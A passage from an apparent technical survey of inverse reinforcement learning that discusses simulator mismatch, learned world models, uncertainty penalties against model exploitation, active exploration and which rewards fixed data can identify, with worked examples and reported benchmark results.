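where R_max is the largest absolute reward. To get d, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities for each state and action, and take the largest total.

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 90d. A policy can collect at most 10, and guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires d to be below about 0.011. For an action with two possible outcomes, the simulator must then have their probabilities right to within about 0.6 percentage points. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier rises to 9,900. Because d is the largest error anywhere, one badly wrong row makes the bound useless, even if that row describes an alley no sensible policy would enter. This accuracy is sufficient but not necessary, so a cruder simulator may still work.

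A small example by Viano and colleagues shows how the loss arises. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state, worth 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a bad state, worth −1. In the expert's environment the good action fails 10% of the time, so the expert ends up in the bad state on 10% of attempts even though it always takes the good action. In the learner's environment the good action never fails, so the learner can only match how often the expert reaches each state by choosing the bad action 10% of the time. At γ = 0.9 this lowers the learner's return by 1.8, a tenth of the 18 that the general bound allows, though both the loss and the bound grow in proportion to the mismatch.

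The proposed remedy is to train the learner against an opponent. With probability 1 − α, the opponent takes control and makes the worst available move, and the learner must still match the expert's frequencies. In the example, an opponent that takes control 10% of the time causes all the visits to the bad state, so the learner can always choose the good action and the loss disappears.

In gridworlds where the expert faced up to a 20% chance of jumping to a random cell, the ordinary learner did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed much closer to a policy trained on the true reward. When the mismatch was small, the robust learner was sometimes slightly worse because it was too cautious. These comparisons use the best-performing α for each setting. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to half of d, but this requires at least a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics.

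### Learning the model on the real robot

Practising on the expert's own machine avoids the mismatch, but real interaction is slow, and adversarial methods have often needed thousands of attempts. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, reduced the time needed to under 40 minutes for some tasks with a system called MPAIL2. While the robot works, MPAIL2 learns a world model, which is a model of the dynamics that it can use to simulate trajectories. The demonstrations contain observations of the task but no actions, so the robot also has to learn which movements produce those observations.

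The system compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and learns to predict how an action will change that list. A separate network learns a reward for moving from one compressed state to the next, with high rewards for transitions from the demonstrations and low rewards for everything the robot has done so far. To choose an action, a planner simulates many short plans, scores each by its predicted rewards and the estimated value of where it ends, and carries out the start of a high-scoring one. The reward has no influence on the compressed states. When Han and colleagues let the reward and value networks shape them too, the states lost most of their information in four of five runs.

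On a pick-and-place task, MPAIL2 reached 82% success. Behavioural cloning reached 12% although it had the expert's actions, and a reinforcement-learning method that received both actions and rewards never succeeded. Removing the planner from MPAIL2 cut its success to 16%, and removing the world model as well cut it to zero. The researchers measured the success of several saved versions and took the 82% from the best one. The final version reached 68%. The reinforcement-learning method also lacked the pre-trained vision it normally uses, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform with more preparation.

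Some of what the robot learned carried over to new tasks. After learning to push a block one way, the robot took 20 minutes to reach 90% success at pushing it the other way. Learning from scratch took 50 minutes to reach 88%. Transferring only the compression and the dynamics worked about as well as transferring everything, which suggests that most of the benefit came from knowing how the block moves.

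The model's predictions were good only for the near future. Han and colleagues took 99 block-pushing episodes that the model had not trained on, replayed the robot's actions through it, and compared the predicted rewards with the learned reward for the actual outcomes. One step ahead, the error was 7% of the reward's spread within an episode. Seven steps ahead, at the planner's horizon, it was 43%. Early in training, assuming that the reward would stay the same gave better predictions beyond one step than the model did. The model's predictions also depended only modestly on the action. Replacing the real action with another plausible one raised the one-step error by about 9%.

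A robot that replans after each step can tolerate prediction errors, because it soon observes the real outcome, which becomes training data. Offline methods can't collect new data to correct their errors, so they have to penalise uncertain predictions.

### Choosing where to look

In all these loops the learner goes wherever its current reward estimate is high, which isn't necessarily where it would learn the most. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) has the learner explore to reduce its uncertainty about the reward and query the expert's action in each state it reaches. If an expert is available to answer, these queries show what the expert would do in states the demonstrations don't cover, which is information that guided cost learning and AIRL don't collect.

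They assume a strictly optimal expert and tasks that last H steps, and show how mistakes about behaviour and about dynamics add up to an error in the reward:

|r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| ≤ A(s,a) |π(a|s) − π̂(a|s)| + Σ V(s′) |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)|

The hats mark estimates, and A(s,a) is how much the expert would lose by taking action a. Errors in estimating the expert's choice matter more when that loss is large, and errors in the transition probabilities matter more when the next state is valuable. For every reward that truly explains the expert, the inequality guarantees a nearby one among the rewards that fit the estimates, but it doesn't identify which reward the expert has.

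The algorithm, AceIRL, keeps an uncertainty for each state and action that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. It plans a route through the most uncertain places, follows it for a batch of episodes while recording transitions and expert actions, and repeats until the remaining uncertainty is small enough. A refined version concentrates on places that a plausibly optimal policy would visit. Lindner and colleagues prove that in the worst case AceIRL needs no more samples, up to constants and logarithms, than a learner that can sample any state at will:

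H⁵ R_max² × (number of states) × (number of actions) / ε²

where ε is the permitted loss in value. For the city's 3,000 turns, trips of 20 steps, rewards up to 1 and ε = 1, this comes to about 10 billion. Real problems are rarely that hard, and in simulations AceIRL clearly beat simpler ways of exploring. But the figure shows how little the worst-case guarantee says about a learner with an ordinary budget.

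### Choosing the environment

Even after exploring one environment completely, a learner can identify the reward only up to potential-based shaping. Observing the same expert in a second, sufficiently different environment can remove this ambiguity. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time, so the choice of environment matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose, from a fixed list, the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration.

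The method measures how strongly the best policy in each environment would respond to a small change in the reward. If a change does not alter that policy, as with shaping or a new reward in an unreachable state, the learner cannot detect it in that environment. The learner first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the directions in which the reward is still uncertain.

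Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal. After the first phase, their bound on the worst loss in any listed environment is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. It grows with the number of independent directions of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, but not with the number of environments. For a learner that cycles through the environments, the corresponding bound does grow with their number. With 100 environments and 10 directions, the bound for active choice is therefore about ten times smaller. For an environment outside the list, a further error remains if the best policy there depends on something that none of the listed environments reveals. More demonstrations cannot reduce this error.

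In one experiment, each method had 100 demonstrations from ten random environments with 20 states. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Ten environments that all differ to a similar degree | Ten environments that differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first pass | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
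| IRL in a single environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in a single environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments actively mattered most when some were nearly redundant and others unusual. With a single environment, inferring a reward did worse than cloning, so an ambiguous reward does not necessarily help in new conditions. The version without a first phase did best, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. Villin and colleagues think their proof requires a longer first phase than necessary.

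In a second experiment, with 100 random mazes, a learner that actively chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The active learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the cells it can reach.

The method computes the best policy in every environment on the list, so the learner must already know the dynamics or have good simulators. The method reduces ambiguity about the reward, while AceIRL reduces uncertainty about the dynamics and the expert's choices.

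### When interaction is necessary

Consulting experts is expensive, and cloning a fixed set of demonstrations is sometimes enough. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, analysed which problems require more than this. Their learner aims to earn as much reward as the expert, without necessarily recovering the reward function. They assume it has a list of candidate value functions that includes the expert's.

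If the learner can query the expert for actions in the states it reaches, a short list of candidates is enough. The OVI algorithm learns the policy one step at a time, starting from the first. At each step it runs the policy learned so far, queries the expert for actions in the resulting states, and searches for actions that score about as well as the expert's under every candidate. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the length of the list and doesn't depend on the number of states.

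The same list of candidate value functions can be almost useless offline. Viano and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems with only two candidate value functions. To come within ε of the expert's return, any offline method needs a number of demonstrations at least proportional to the number of states divided by ε. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 100,000 demonstrations.

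For methods that choose actions only by their estimated values, even infinitely many demonstrations may not be enough. Suppose that left and right are equally good at our driver's first junction, and that she always goes left. The right turn leads to a second junction, where one road is worth 1 and the other 0. She knows which is better, but has never been recorded there. The two candidate value functions differ only at that junction, so recordings of her usual route can't distinguish them. A learner that rates both first turns equally takes the right one half the time, and may then pick the wrong road half the time, which loses a quarter of the available reward. Asking the expert once at the second junction would prevent this. A clone would avoid the loss by always going left, but in problems with many starting points it needs examples from nearly all of them, so the amount of data it needs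 depends on the number of states.

In another construction, the learner knows the exact reward function, can act in the environment and can question the expert, but still needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of states divided by ε. The reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them, whereas a value function identifies both.

The advantage of interaction also depends on how well the learner can represent the expert's behaviour. In four simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues trained learners with networks of different sizes to imitate an expert whose network had 64 units per layer. When the learners' networks were the same size as the expert's, behavioural cloning and an interactive version of it both did well. As the learners' networks shrank to as few as two units, both methods did worse, while OVI still did well.

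The offline barrier no longer applies if the expert is optimal and its visits cover the state space well enough. SPOIL, an existing offline method, then succeeds with the same short list of value functions. In the example, a driver who sometimes took the right turn would eventually show which road she prefers after it. Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to meet in practice.

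## Learned world models with penalties for uncertainty (from 2023)

A learner that cannot act in the environment can fit a world model to a fixed set of recorded transitions, then run maximum-entropy IRL inside that model. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, warn that this often works badly in continuous, high-dimensional state spaces. One reason is that a planner searches the whole model for reward, including regions where no data support the model's predictions.

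### A shortcut that does not exist

Suppose our driver cares only about time, so her reward is −1 for each minute on the road, without discounting. From one junction, the main road gets her home in 10 minutes. There is also a dead-end alley, and anyone who enters it has to come back and take the main road, which takes 20 minutes in total. A soft-optimal driver would try the alley about once in 22,000 trips, so it never appears in her 200 recorded trips. No taxi has recorded it either, so the model's prediction comes from similar streets nearby. Suppose those streets all lead towards her home, and the model predicts that the alley gets her there in 4 minutes.

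With the true reward of −1 per minute, a soft-optimal planner in this model takes the alley on 99.8% of trips and averages 4 minutes. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this "model exploitation". In ordinary planning it produces a bad route, but in IRL it also corrupts the inferred reward. The driver spends 10 minutes on the road and the planner spends 4, so the update raises the reward for a minute of driving. At a reward of 0, the planner still takes the alley half the time, so the updates continue and the reward becomes positive, which implies that the driver likes spending time on the road. Even with a correct map, a car trained on this reward would seek the longest route home.

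Other junctions, where she picks the quicker of two familiar roads, would bring the estimate back down. A more flexible reward could also leave the value of time unchanged and give the alley a low reward. In both cases, the update corrects for trips that nobody could make.

Penalizing uncertain predictions reduces the damage. With a penalty of 10 for entering a street with no data, the alley is worth −14 and the main road −10, so the planner takes the alley on only 1.8% of trips. The gap in average journey time falls from 6 minutes to 0.1 minutes, which is small enough for the evidence from other junctions to outweigh easily.

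Researchers first developed uncertainty penalties for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include rewards. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* that value estimates for poorly covered actions are noisy, so a planner that picks the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate. The remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract an amount roughly proportional to 1/√n from the estimated value of an action recorded n times. The penalty for an action recorded once is about ten times the penalty for an action recorded a hundred times.

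### Building caution into the reward

Yue and colleagues call the corresponding problem in IRL *reward extrapolation error*. The demonstrations cover few states, and a neural-network reward can take almost any value elsewhere. It may therefore misrepresent the task and mislead an agent that leaves the familiar states. Their method, CLARE, adds a second dataset from a weaker policy to widen the coverage. It trains seven dynamics networks on all the data, keeps the best five, and then alternates between two steps:

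1. Improve the policy inside the learned model, using the current reward.
2. Lower the reward on the states and actions that this policy visits in the model, and raise it on recorded ones, according to a weight for each recording.

CLARE differs from maximum-entropy IRL in how it weights the recordings. At first, the expert's recordings share all the weight equally. CLARE then removes the weight from any expert recording where the networks' uncertainty exceeds a threshold u, and spreads it evenly over all recordings below the threshold, including those from the weaker policy. Suppose there are 5,000 recordings from the expert and 5,000 from the weaker policy, with 1,000 of each above the threshold. The expert's recordings end up with 90% of the weight and the weaker policy's with 10%.

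A bound on how far the learned policy's average reward can fall below the expert's motivates this rule. With rewards between −1 and 1, the shortfall is at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × (model error where the policy goes) + 2 × (mismatch with the expert's recorded visits) + 2 × (sampling error in those recordings)

The policy that minimises this bound copies the expert except where the model is too inaccurate. At γ = 0.99, the value in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the cutoff is about one percentage point more misplaced probability than the model has at its best. Nobody can measure the true error offline, so CLARE instead uses the spread of outcomes that the networks predict and leaves u as a setting to tune.

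Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. On half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, the expert scores 10,749 and a partly trained "medium" policy scores 4,668. With 5,000 recordings from each, CLARE scored 4,889 and behavioural cloning scored 2,375. With only 10,000 expert recordings, CLARE scored 4,975, less than half the expert's score. In another test with 50,000 medium recordings, CLARE's score rose from 4,754 with 2,000 expert recordings to 11,122 with 100,000.

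The quality of the second dataset mattered too. On half-cheetah, CLARE scored 1,714 with 5,000 expert recordings alone. Adding 5,000 medium recordings raised this to 4,889, but adding 5,000 random ones lowered it to 1,114. Random data can help the model learn the dynamics, but CLARE also rewards some of the behaviour in them.

For each experiment, Yue and colleagues tried three values of u and reported the best. With the random data on half-cheetah, the three scores ranged from 453 to 1,119. A user with only a fixed dataset could not choose u this way, because computing the scores requires the true reward and the real environment.

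CLARE's reward is also hard to interpret as a driver's preferences. A low value for a street can mean that the driver avoids it, or only that the model is uncertain there. Yue and colleagues found that an agent trained on the learned reward in the real environment performed more steadily than one trained on the true reward, which they attribute to this built-in caution. The caution is useful for controlling a robot, but it would mislead an economist who wanted to know what drivers value.

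### Keeping the penalty separate

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, put the caution in the planner instead. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, begins with two steps that it carries out once:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on the transition data. Each network predicts the next state as a bell curve with a mean and a spread.
2. Define a penalty U(s,a), for example minus the largest spread that any network predicts for that state and action.

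It then repeats three more:

3. Improve the policy a little inside the world model, where each step earns r(s,a) + U(s,a) plus a bonus for randomness.
4. Take one trajectory from the expert's data, and simulate another with the current policy.
5. Adjust the reward parameters θ in the direction

Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ) along the expert's trajectory − Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ) along the simulated one

where ∇r is the derivative of the reward with respect to θ. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is the familiar difference between the expert's feature totals and the policy's. The penalty doesn't appear in the formula because it doesn't depend on θ. It affects the reward only by changing where the simulated trajectories go.

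Kang compares this procedure to Hotz and Miller's from 1993, since both first estimate the dynamics and then use them to compute values and fit the reward. Kang concludes that the two have much the same strengths and weaknesses, and regards the penalty as a separate component that researchers could add to other estimators.

The penalty has its own term, but it still affects the inferred reward wherever the expert takes a penalised action. At junction A, the expert goes right 12% of the time. If right never leads to B, the reward gap between left and right is 1.99. Suppose the data contain few recordings of right, so it receives a penalty of 1. The penalty explains part of the expert's preference for left, so the inferred gap shrinks to 0.99. An agent that uses this reward without the penalty will turn right 27% of the time.

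### Where the model has to be accurate

Zeng and colleagues prove that their method doesn't need a model that is accurate everywhere. They want the reward that maximises L(θ), the discounted log-probability of the expert's actions under the policy that plans in the world model. Their algorithm instead maximises a simpler quantity, L̂(θ), the expert's discounted total of r + U, minus the value of the starting state in the model.

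To see how the two are related, write the log-probability of one action as

Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + U(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

and add these up along the expert's real trajectory. If the model correctly predicts the average value of the next state, each −V(s) cancels with the prediction from the step before, which leaves L̂. Any remaining difference comes from wrong predictions at steps the expert took. Therefore

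|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ γC/(1 − γ) × (average of Σ |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)| over the expert's steps)

where C is the largest reward, plus the largest penalty, plus the logarithm of the number of actions, all divided by 1 − γ. With three actions, γ = 0.9, and rewards and penalties of at most 1, the multiplier is about 280. An average error of 0.01 could then change the log-likelihood by up to 2.8.

A theorem turns this bound into a sample size. Let Ω be the set of state-action pairs that the expert visits with positive probability, and S_E the set of states it visits. With probability 1 − δ, the reward that maximises L̂ comes within ε of the highest possible L if the data contain at least

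4γ²C²c² |Ω| |S_E| ln(|Ω|/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

transitions, spread over every pair in Ω, where c depends only on δ. For the driver's 52 recorded turns and 40 junctions, |Ω| |S_E| is 2,080. For the whole city it would be 3 million. Strictly, Ω does contain every turn that a soft-optimal driver could reach. Even for the 52 turns, with ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and the values above, the formula gives about 4.5 billion transitions times c². The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, and Kang notes that the guarantees don't carry over directly to neural networks.

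The theorem doesn't rule out the invented shortcut either. The policy in L plans with the learned model, so the shortcut affects L and L̂ equally. In the example, the model perfectly predicts every turn the driver takes, so the bound is zero, but without a penalty the learner still infers that she likes traffic. Only the penalty can protect against such errors, and the theorem holds whether or not the penalty is well chosen.

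### Mixed results on simulated robots

Zeng and colleagues tested Offline ML-IRL on three simulated robots from D4RL. The "medium" datasets contain a million transitions from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-replay" datasets contain everything recorded while a policy was being trained. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) describes "medium-expert" as an even split between medium-level and expert-level data. The learners received the data without rewards, along with 5,000 expert steps, or five full episodes.

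| Robot and transition data | Offline ML-IRL | Behavioural cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 9,237 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437 | 12,175 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Walker, medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 3,995 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 292 | 5,384 |
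| Walker, medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 959 | 5,384 |
| Hopper, medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 3,046 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888 | 3,512 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |

ValueDICE is an imitation method that doesn't infer an explicit reward. Like behavioral cloning, it used only the expert steps, so its scores don't depend on the transition data.

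Offline ML-IRL had the best score in all six tests on half-cheetah and walker, but in none of the three on hopper. With medium data on hopper, it did worse than cloning, though the difference may be due to chance because its scores varied widely across the six runs (a spread of 717). It came closest to the expert with medium-expert data, reaching 92% of the expert's score on half-cheetah. Zeng and colleagues point out that this dataset has the best coverage of the states the expert visits, which they recommend based on their theory. But half of the data comes from an expert-level policy, which few real users would have. The half-cheetah result with medium data is more impressive, since its score of 7,641 is well above the 4,668 that Yue and colleagues give for the medium policy itself.

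The method needed few demonstrations. With a single expert episode and medium-expert data, it still scored 10,812 on half-cheetah, while cloning fell to 2,799. Zeng and colleagues also used the reward learned with medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then trained a new policy on them. This worked about as well as running the whole method on medium-replay. But the robot and its dynamics stayed the same, so the test doesn't show that the reward would work in a different environment.

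On half-cheetah with medium data, CLARE scored 841 in Zeng and colleagues' tests but 4,978 in Yue and colleagues' own tests, which used the same number of expert steps and 50,000 medium ones. Zeng and colleagues argue that CLARE learns to imitate the mixture when demonstrations are scarce and most of the data come from a weaker policy. Yue and colleagues' results partly support this, because 4,978 is close to the medium policy's score. But imitating the medium policy should earn about 4,700, so imitation alone doesn't explain the 841. CLARE also did even worse with medium-expert data, where half the mixture is expert-level.

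Zeng and colleagues also suggest that CLARE is sensitive to errors in the learned dynamics. CLARE's results in their tests may also reflect tuning, since they ran its published code but don't explain how they set u. Their tables for 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations list identical CLARE scores, to two decimal places, for half-cheetah with medium and with medium-replay data, so one set may be a copy of the other. The baselines in Yue and colleagues' paper look weak too, since cloning from 10,000 expert steps on half-cheetah scored 242 there and 4,936 in Zeng and colleagues' tests. Given these problems, neither paper is a reliable guide to how well the other's method works.

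The two papers also reach different conclusions about whether a cautious planner is enough. Yue and colleagues put COMBO, a conservative method for offline reinforcement learning, inside maximum-entropy IRL. With expert and medium data, the combination scored below 30 on all four robots they tried, and they concluded that the reward itself has to be conservative. Offline ML-IRL is nearly the same combination, with a different conservative planner, MOPO, and it worked. This could be because it had a million medium transitions for its world model instead of 5,000, or because it used planner settings that earlier researchers had carefully tuned.

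### Offline methods since 2025

Some newer methods avoid learning a world model. In *BiCQL-ML*, Park (2025) argues that the world model and repeated policy evaluation make Offline ML-IRL computationally intensive and less stable. Park's method alternates between fitting Q-values to the current reward and fitting the reward to Q(s,a) − γV(s′) on recorded transitions. It also adds a term that lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the data. This term is the negative log-probability of the recorded actions, which behavioural cloning also minimises, so the method resembles Klein and colleagues' combination of a classifier and a regression. Park reports better results than behavioural cloning, ValueDICE and another imitation method on D4RL, but doesn't compare the method with CLARE or Offline ML-IRL.

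Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, also remove the alternation between reward and policy. They train a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into actions like the expert's. It also learns how the log-probability of an action changes when the action changes slightly. For a soft-optimal expert, this slope matches the slope of Q, so they fit Q to it directly. Adding the same amount to Q for every action in a state leaves the slopes unchanged, so they estimate that amount separately, then use the Bellman equation to get the reward. On simulated maze, kitchen, hand and block-pushing tasks, they report training two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives, with rewards at least as good. The slopes provide much less evidence about actions very different from the expert's than about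 similar ones.

Learned rewards have also helped real robots learn offline. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compares a new reward model with three others on 150 recorded demonstrations of a robot arm moving objects on a table. Each model labelled the same recordings with rewards, and the same algorithm then trained a policy on each labelled set. The policy trained with the new model's rewards succeeded in 83% of 30 trials, while the other three succeeded in 43%, 27% and 17%. The reward alone can therefore make a large difference when the data are fixed, though all the data here were demonstrations of the tasks.

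These studies use different tasks, data and comparison methods, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Offline methods can perform nearly as well as an expert on some simulated robots when the transition data are plentiful and include expert-level behaviour. With weaker data, the scores vary widely between robots and between papers.

### How accurate a world model must be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem with the alley precisely. For a given reward, a model is exploitable if some policy earns more than another in reality but less in the model. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable with finitely many states and actions. If the available policies include every small variation on at least one policy, a model avoids such reversals only if it ranks all the policies as the real environment does, or if they are all equally good in the model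 or in reality. Allowing only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help.

The proof compares how the real value and the model's value change as the policy's probabilities change. If they slope in different directions at any point, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other, so they rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. If they always slope the same way, the two rankings are identical. This argument works for any two value functions on the same states and actions, so it still applies when a penalty is added to the model's rewards. The penalty may correct an overestimate of the alley's value but cause an underestimate for a good road with few recordings.

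Many reversals are too small to matter, as the paper acknowledges. It therefore also asks when a model can never be wrong by more than ε in both directions at once. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let d be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. For ε = 1, the guarantee holds if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

1 + 1/√d

At γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10, so d can be at most about 1.2%. At γ = 0.99, d can be at most about 0.01%. If a model is completely wrong about a single alley, d is 1 and the guarantee covers a horizon of only two steps. No weaker condition on d and γ alone would be enough, although most models with such errors would do better than the worst case.

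The paper keeps the reward fixed, whereas IRL tries many rewards in turn. A model could rank the relevant policies correctly under one candidate reward and incorrectly under the next, so errors that wouldn't matter under the expert's true reward can still affect what IRL learns.

### What a penalty cannot supply

Suppose the alley really is a four-minute shortcut, and the driver avoids it because she hates narrow streets. Her recorded trips and the taxi data are the same as before, so the learner builds the same model, applies the same penalty and infers the same reward. When the alley was a dead end, the penalty rightly stopped the learner from inferring a preference from her route, but here it makes the learner miss a real one. Only information about where the alley leads could distinguish the two cases.

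The penalty also works only if the predicted spread is large where the networks' predictions are unreliable. If the networks all confidently predict that the alley leads home, the spread is small and the planner enters the alley, even if they are wrong. The outcomes of crossing the lifting bridge do vary widely, so the penalty steers the planner away from it even after thousands of recorded crossings.

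A penalty for uncertainty doesn't help much if the agent is forced into states far from the data, where every action may carry a similar penalty.

The driver's choices could provide some of the missing information. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate the reward together with the expert's beliefs about the dynamics, using a prior that expresses how accurate those beliefs are likely to be. They find that the resulting policy is robust when the expert is assumed to know the environment well. Under that assumption, the learner can correct its map of the alley instead of its estimate of the driver's preferences, but if she avoids the alley only because she hates narrow streets, the correction will make the map wrong.

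## What fixed data can and cannot determine (from 2023)

A penalty or a prior lets a learner choose one reward when the data leave several possible. Other researchers have studied which rewards the data leave possible. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) studied the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. In this framing, largest-margin and maximum-entropy methods are different rules for choosing one member of the set.

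### Every reward that fits

A patient goes to the dentist whenever she is due for a check-up. Going leads to a year of healthy teeth. Skipping might lead to healthy teeth or to toothache, but she never skips, so her records don't show which. We might guess that a check-up is worth −1 to her, skipping 0, a healthy year 5 and a year of toothache 2.

Without discounting, going is worth −1 + 5 = 4. If skipping leads to toothache, it is worth 2, and our guess explains why she goes. If skipping leads to healthy teeth, it is worth 5, and she should have stayed at home. So whether our guess belongs to the feasible set depends on an unrecorded transition.

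Metelli and colleagues show that a reward belongs to the set exactly when we can write it as

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − ζ(s,a), summing over next states s′

V can be any function of the state. The penalty ζ is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for all others. In the example, V is 4 before the decision and 5 with healthy teeth, so the reward for going is 4 − 5 = −1. If skipping leads to toothache, where V is 2, a reward of 0 for skipping requires 4 − 2 − ζ = 0, so ζ is 2. If skipping leads to healthy teeth, the same reward would require ζ to be −1, but ζ can't be negative.

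The formula resembles the one for a soft-optimal expert, with −ζ in place of log π(a|s). A soft-optimal expert's choice frequencies determine log π, but a strictly optimal expert's behaviour doesn't determine ζ, because seeing the expert take the best action doesn't show how much worse the others are.

Metelli and colleagues also proved a bound on the error in the learned reward, much like the one behind the exploration algorithm AceIRL. The bound adds the error from mistakes about the dynamics to the error from mistakes about the expert's policy. If skipping leads to toothache half the time and the learner estimates 60%, the error in the reward for skipping is at most 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3. Metelli and colleagues assumed a simulator that can sample any action in any state and an expert who will answer questions about any state, so the learner could make both kinds of mistake as small as it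 liked. From 2023, researchers studied what happens when the learner has neither the simulator nor the expert to query.

### A guarantee along the expert's route

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) proposed an algorithm for fixed data called Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP). RLP estimates the formula above, so the user can choose any V and ζ and get a reward. It estimates P by counting transitions, records which actions the expert takes, and subtracts a pessimistic penalty from every reward. The penalty is largest for actions that don't appear in the data. Because of the penalty, the estimated reward r̂ is, with high probability, never higher than the reward r it estimates.

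Planning is much safer when r̂ can be too low but never too high, because any plan then earns at least as much under r as under r̂. If the expert's total is nearly the same under both, the best plan under r̂ must earn nearly as much under r as the expert does. If r̂ could also be too high, the planner might choose a plan because its reward is overestimated, as it did with the imaginary shortcut through the alley.

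To get the error below ε, the number of recorded episodes has to grow in proportion to

H⁴ × S × C* × log N / ε²

ignoring constants and some logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode and S the number of states. Log N reflects how many different functions V the user wants the guarantee to cover, and is at most roughly S. C* is the concentrability coefficient, which measures coverage with the same ratios as Jiang and Xie but averages them instead of taking the largest, so a few poorly covered pairs do less damage. But if the policy of interest is the expert's and the data omit something she does, C* is infinite. The data therefore have to stay fairly close to the expert's own behaviour.

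The best case is a dataset of the expert's own trajectories, for which C* is 1 and H⁴ improves to H³. For the city with 1,000 junctions, trips of 20 steps and ε = 1, the main term is still about 8 billion trips if V can be anything. To cover only 1,000 particular choices of V and ζ, it falls to about 55 million. Zhao and colleagues also prove that some problems of this size need on the order of 1.2 million trips with any algorithm. The two limits nearly match when there are at least as many actions as states, but a city has far more junctions than turns at each one, so the true requirement could lie anywhere in between.

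Apart from log N, the formula resembles the one for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that inferring a reward is not much harder than planning with a known one. But their setting makes the problem easier by providing, for every recorded state, an action the expert would take there, or at least a label for whether she would take the recorded action. Location traces from taxis would not be enough unless our driver went through them and said what she would have done at each junction.

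### Optimal only where the expert goes

Lazzati and colleagues argue that the feasible set is the wrong target for this work. As Metelli and colleagues defined it, the set requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including those the expert never reaches, and nobody can check that with fixed data. Yet some rewards that explain the expert are easy to find, such as one that gives 0 for every action the expert took and −1 for everything else.

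They therefore require only that the expert earn the highest possible total reward from the starting states. They prove that this restricts her actions only in states she reaches. It no longer matters what the driver would do at the 960 unseen junctions. An agent trained on such a reward might choose differently at those junctions, but it never reaches them if it starts where she starts and plans well.

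The learner still needs to know where untried actions lead, however, and more data of the same kind can't provide this. Two towns could differ only in what follows a skipped check-up, with toothache in one and healthy teeth in the other. The patient always goes, so her records are the same in both. Our guess about her reward belongs to the feasible set in the first town but not in the second. An algorithm given only the records can't distinguish the towns, so it must get at least one of the two sets wrong, even with infinitely many records. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for any dataset that leaves out part of the state-action space, even if the learner is given the expert's whole policy. Under their new definition, the result doesn't apply to gaps in parts of the space that no policy can reach.

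Lazzati and colleagues propose learning two other sets instead. Both are defined using all the dynamics that agree with the data wherever there are recordings and are arbitrary everywhere else. The inner set contains the rewards that explain the expert's behavior under all of these dynamics, and the outer set contains those that explain it under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and they prove that no tighter pair of sets is learnable from the same data.

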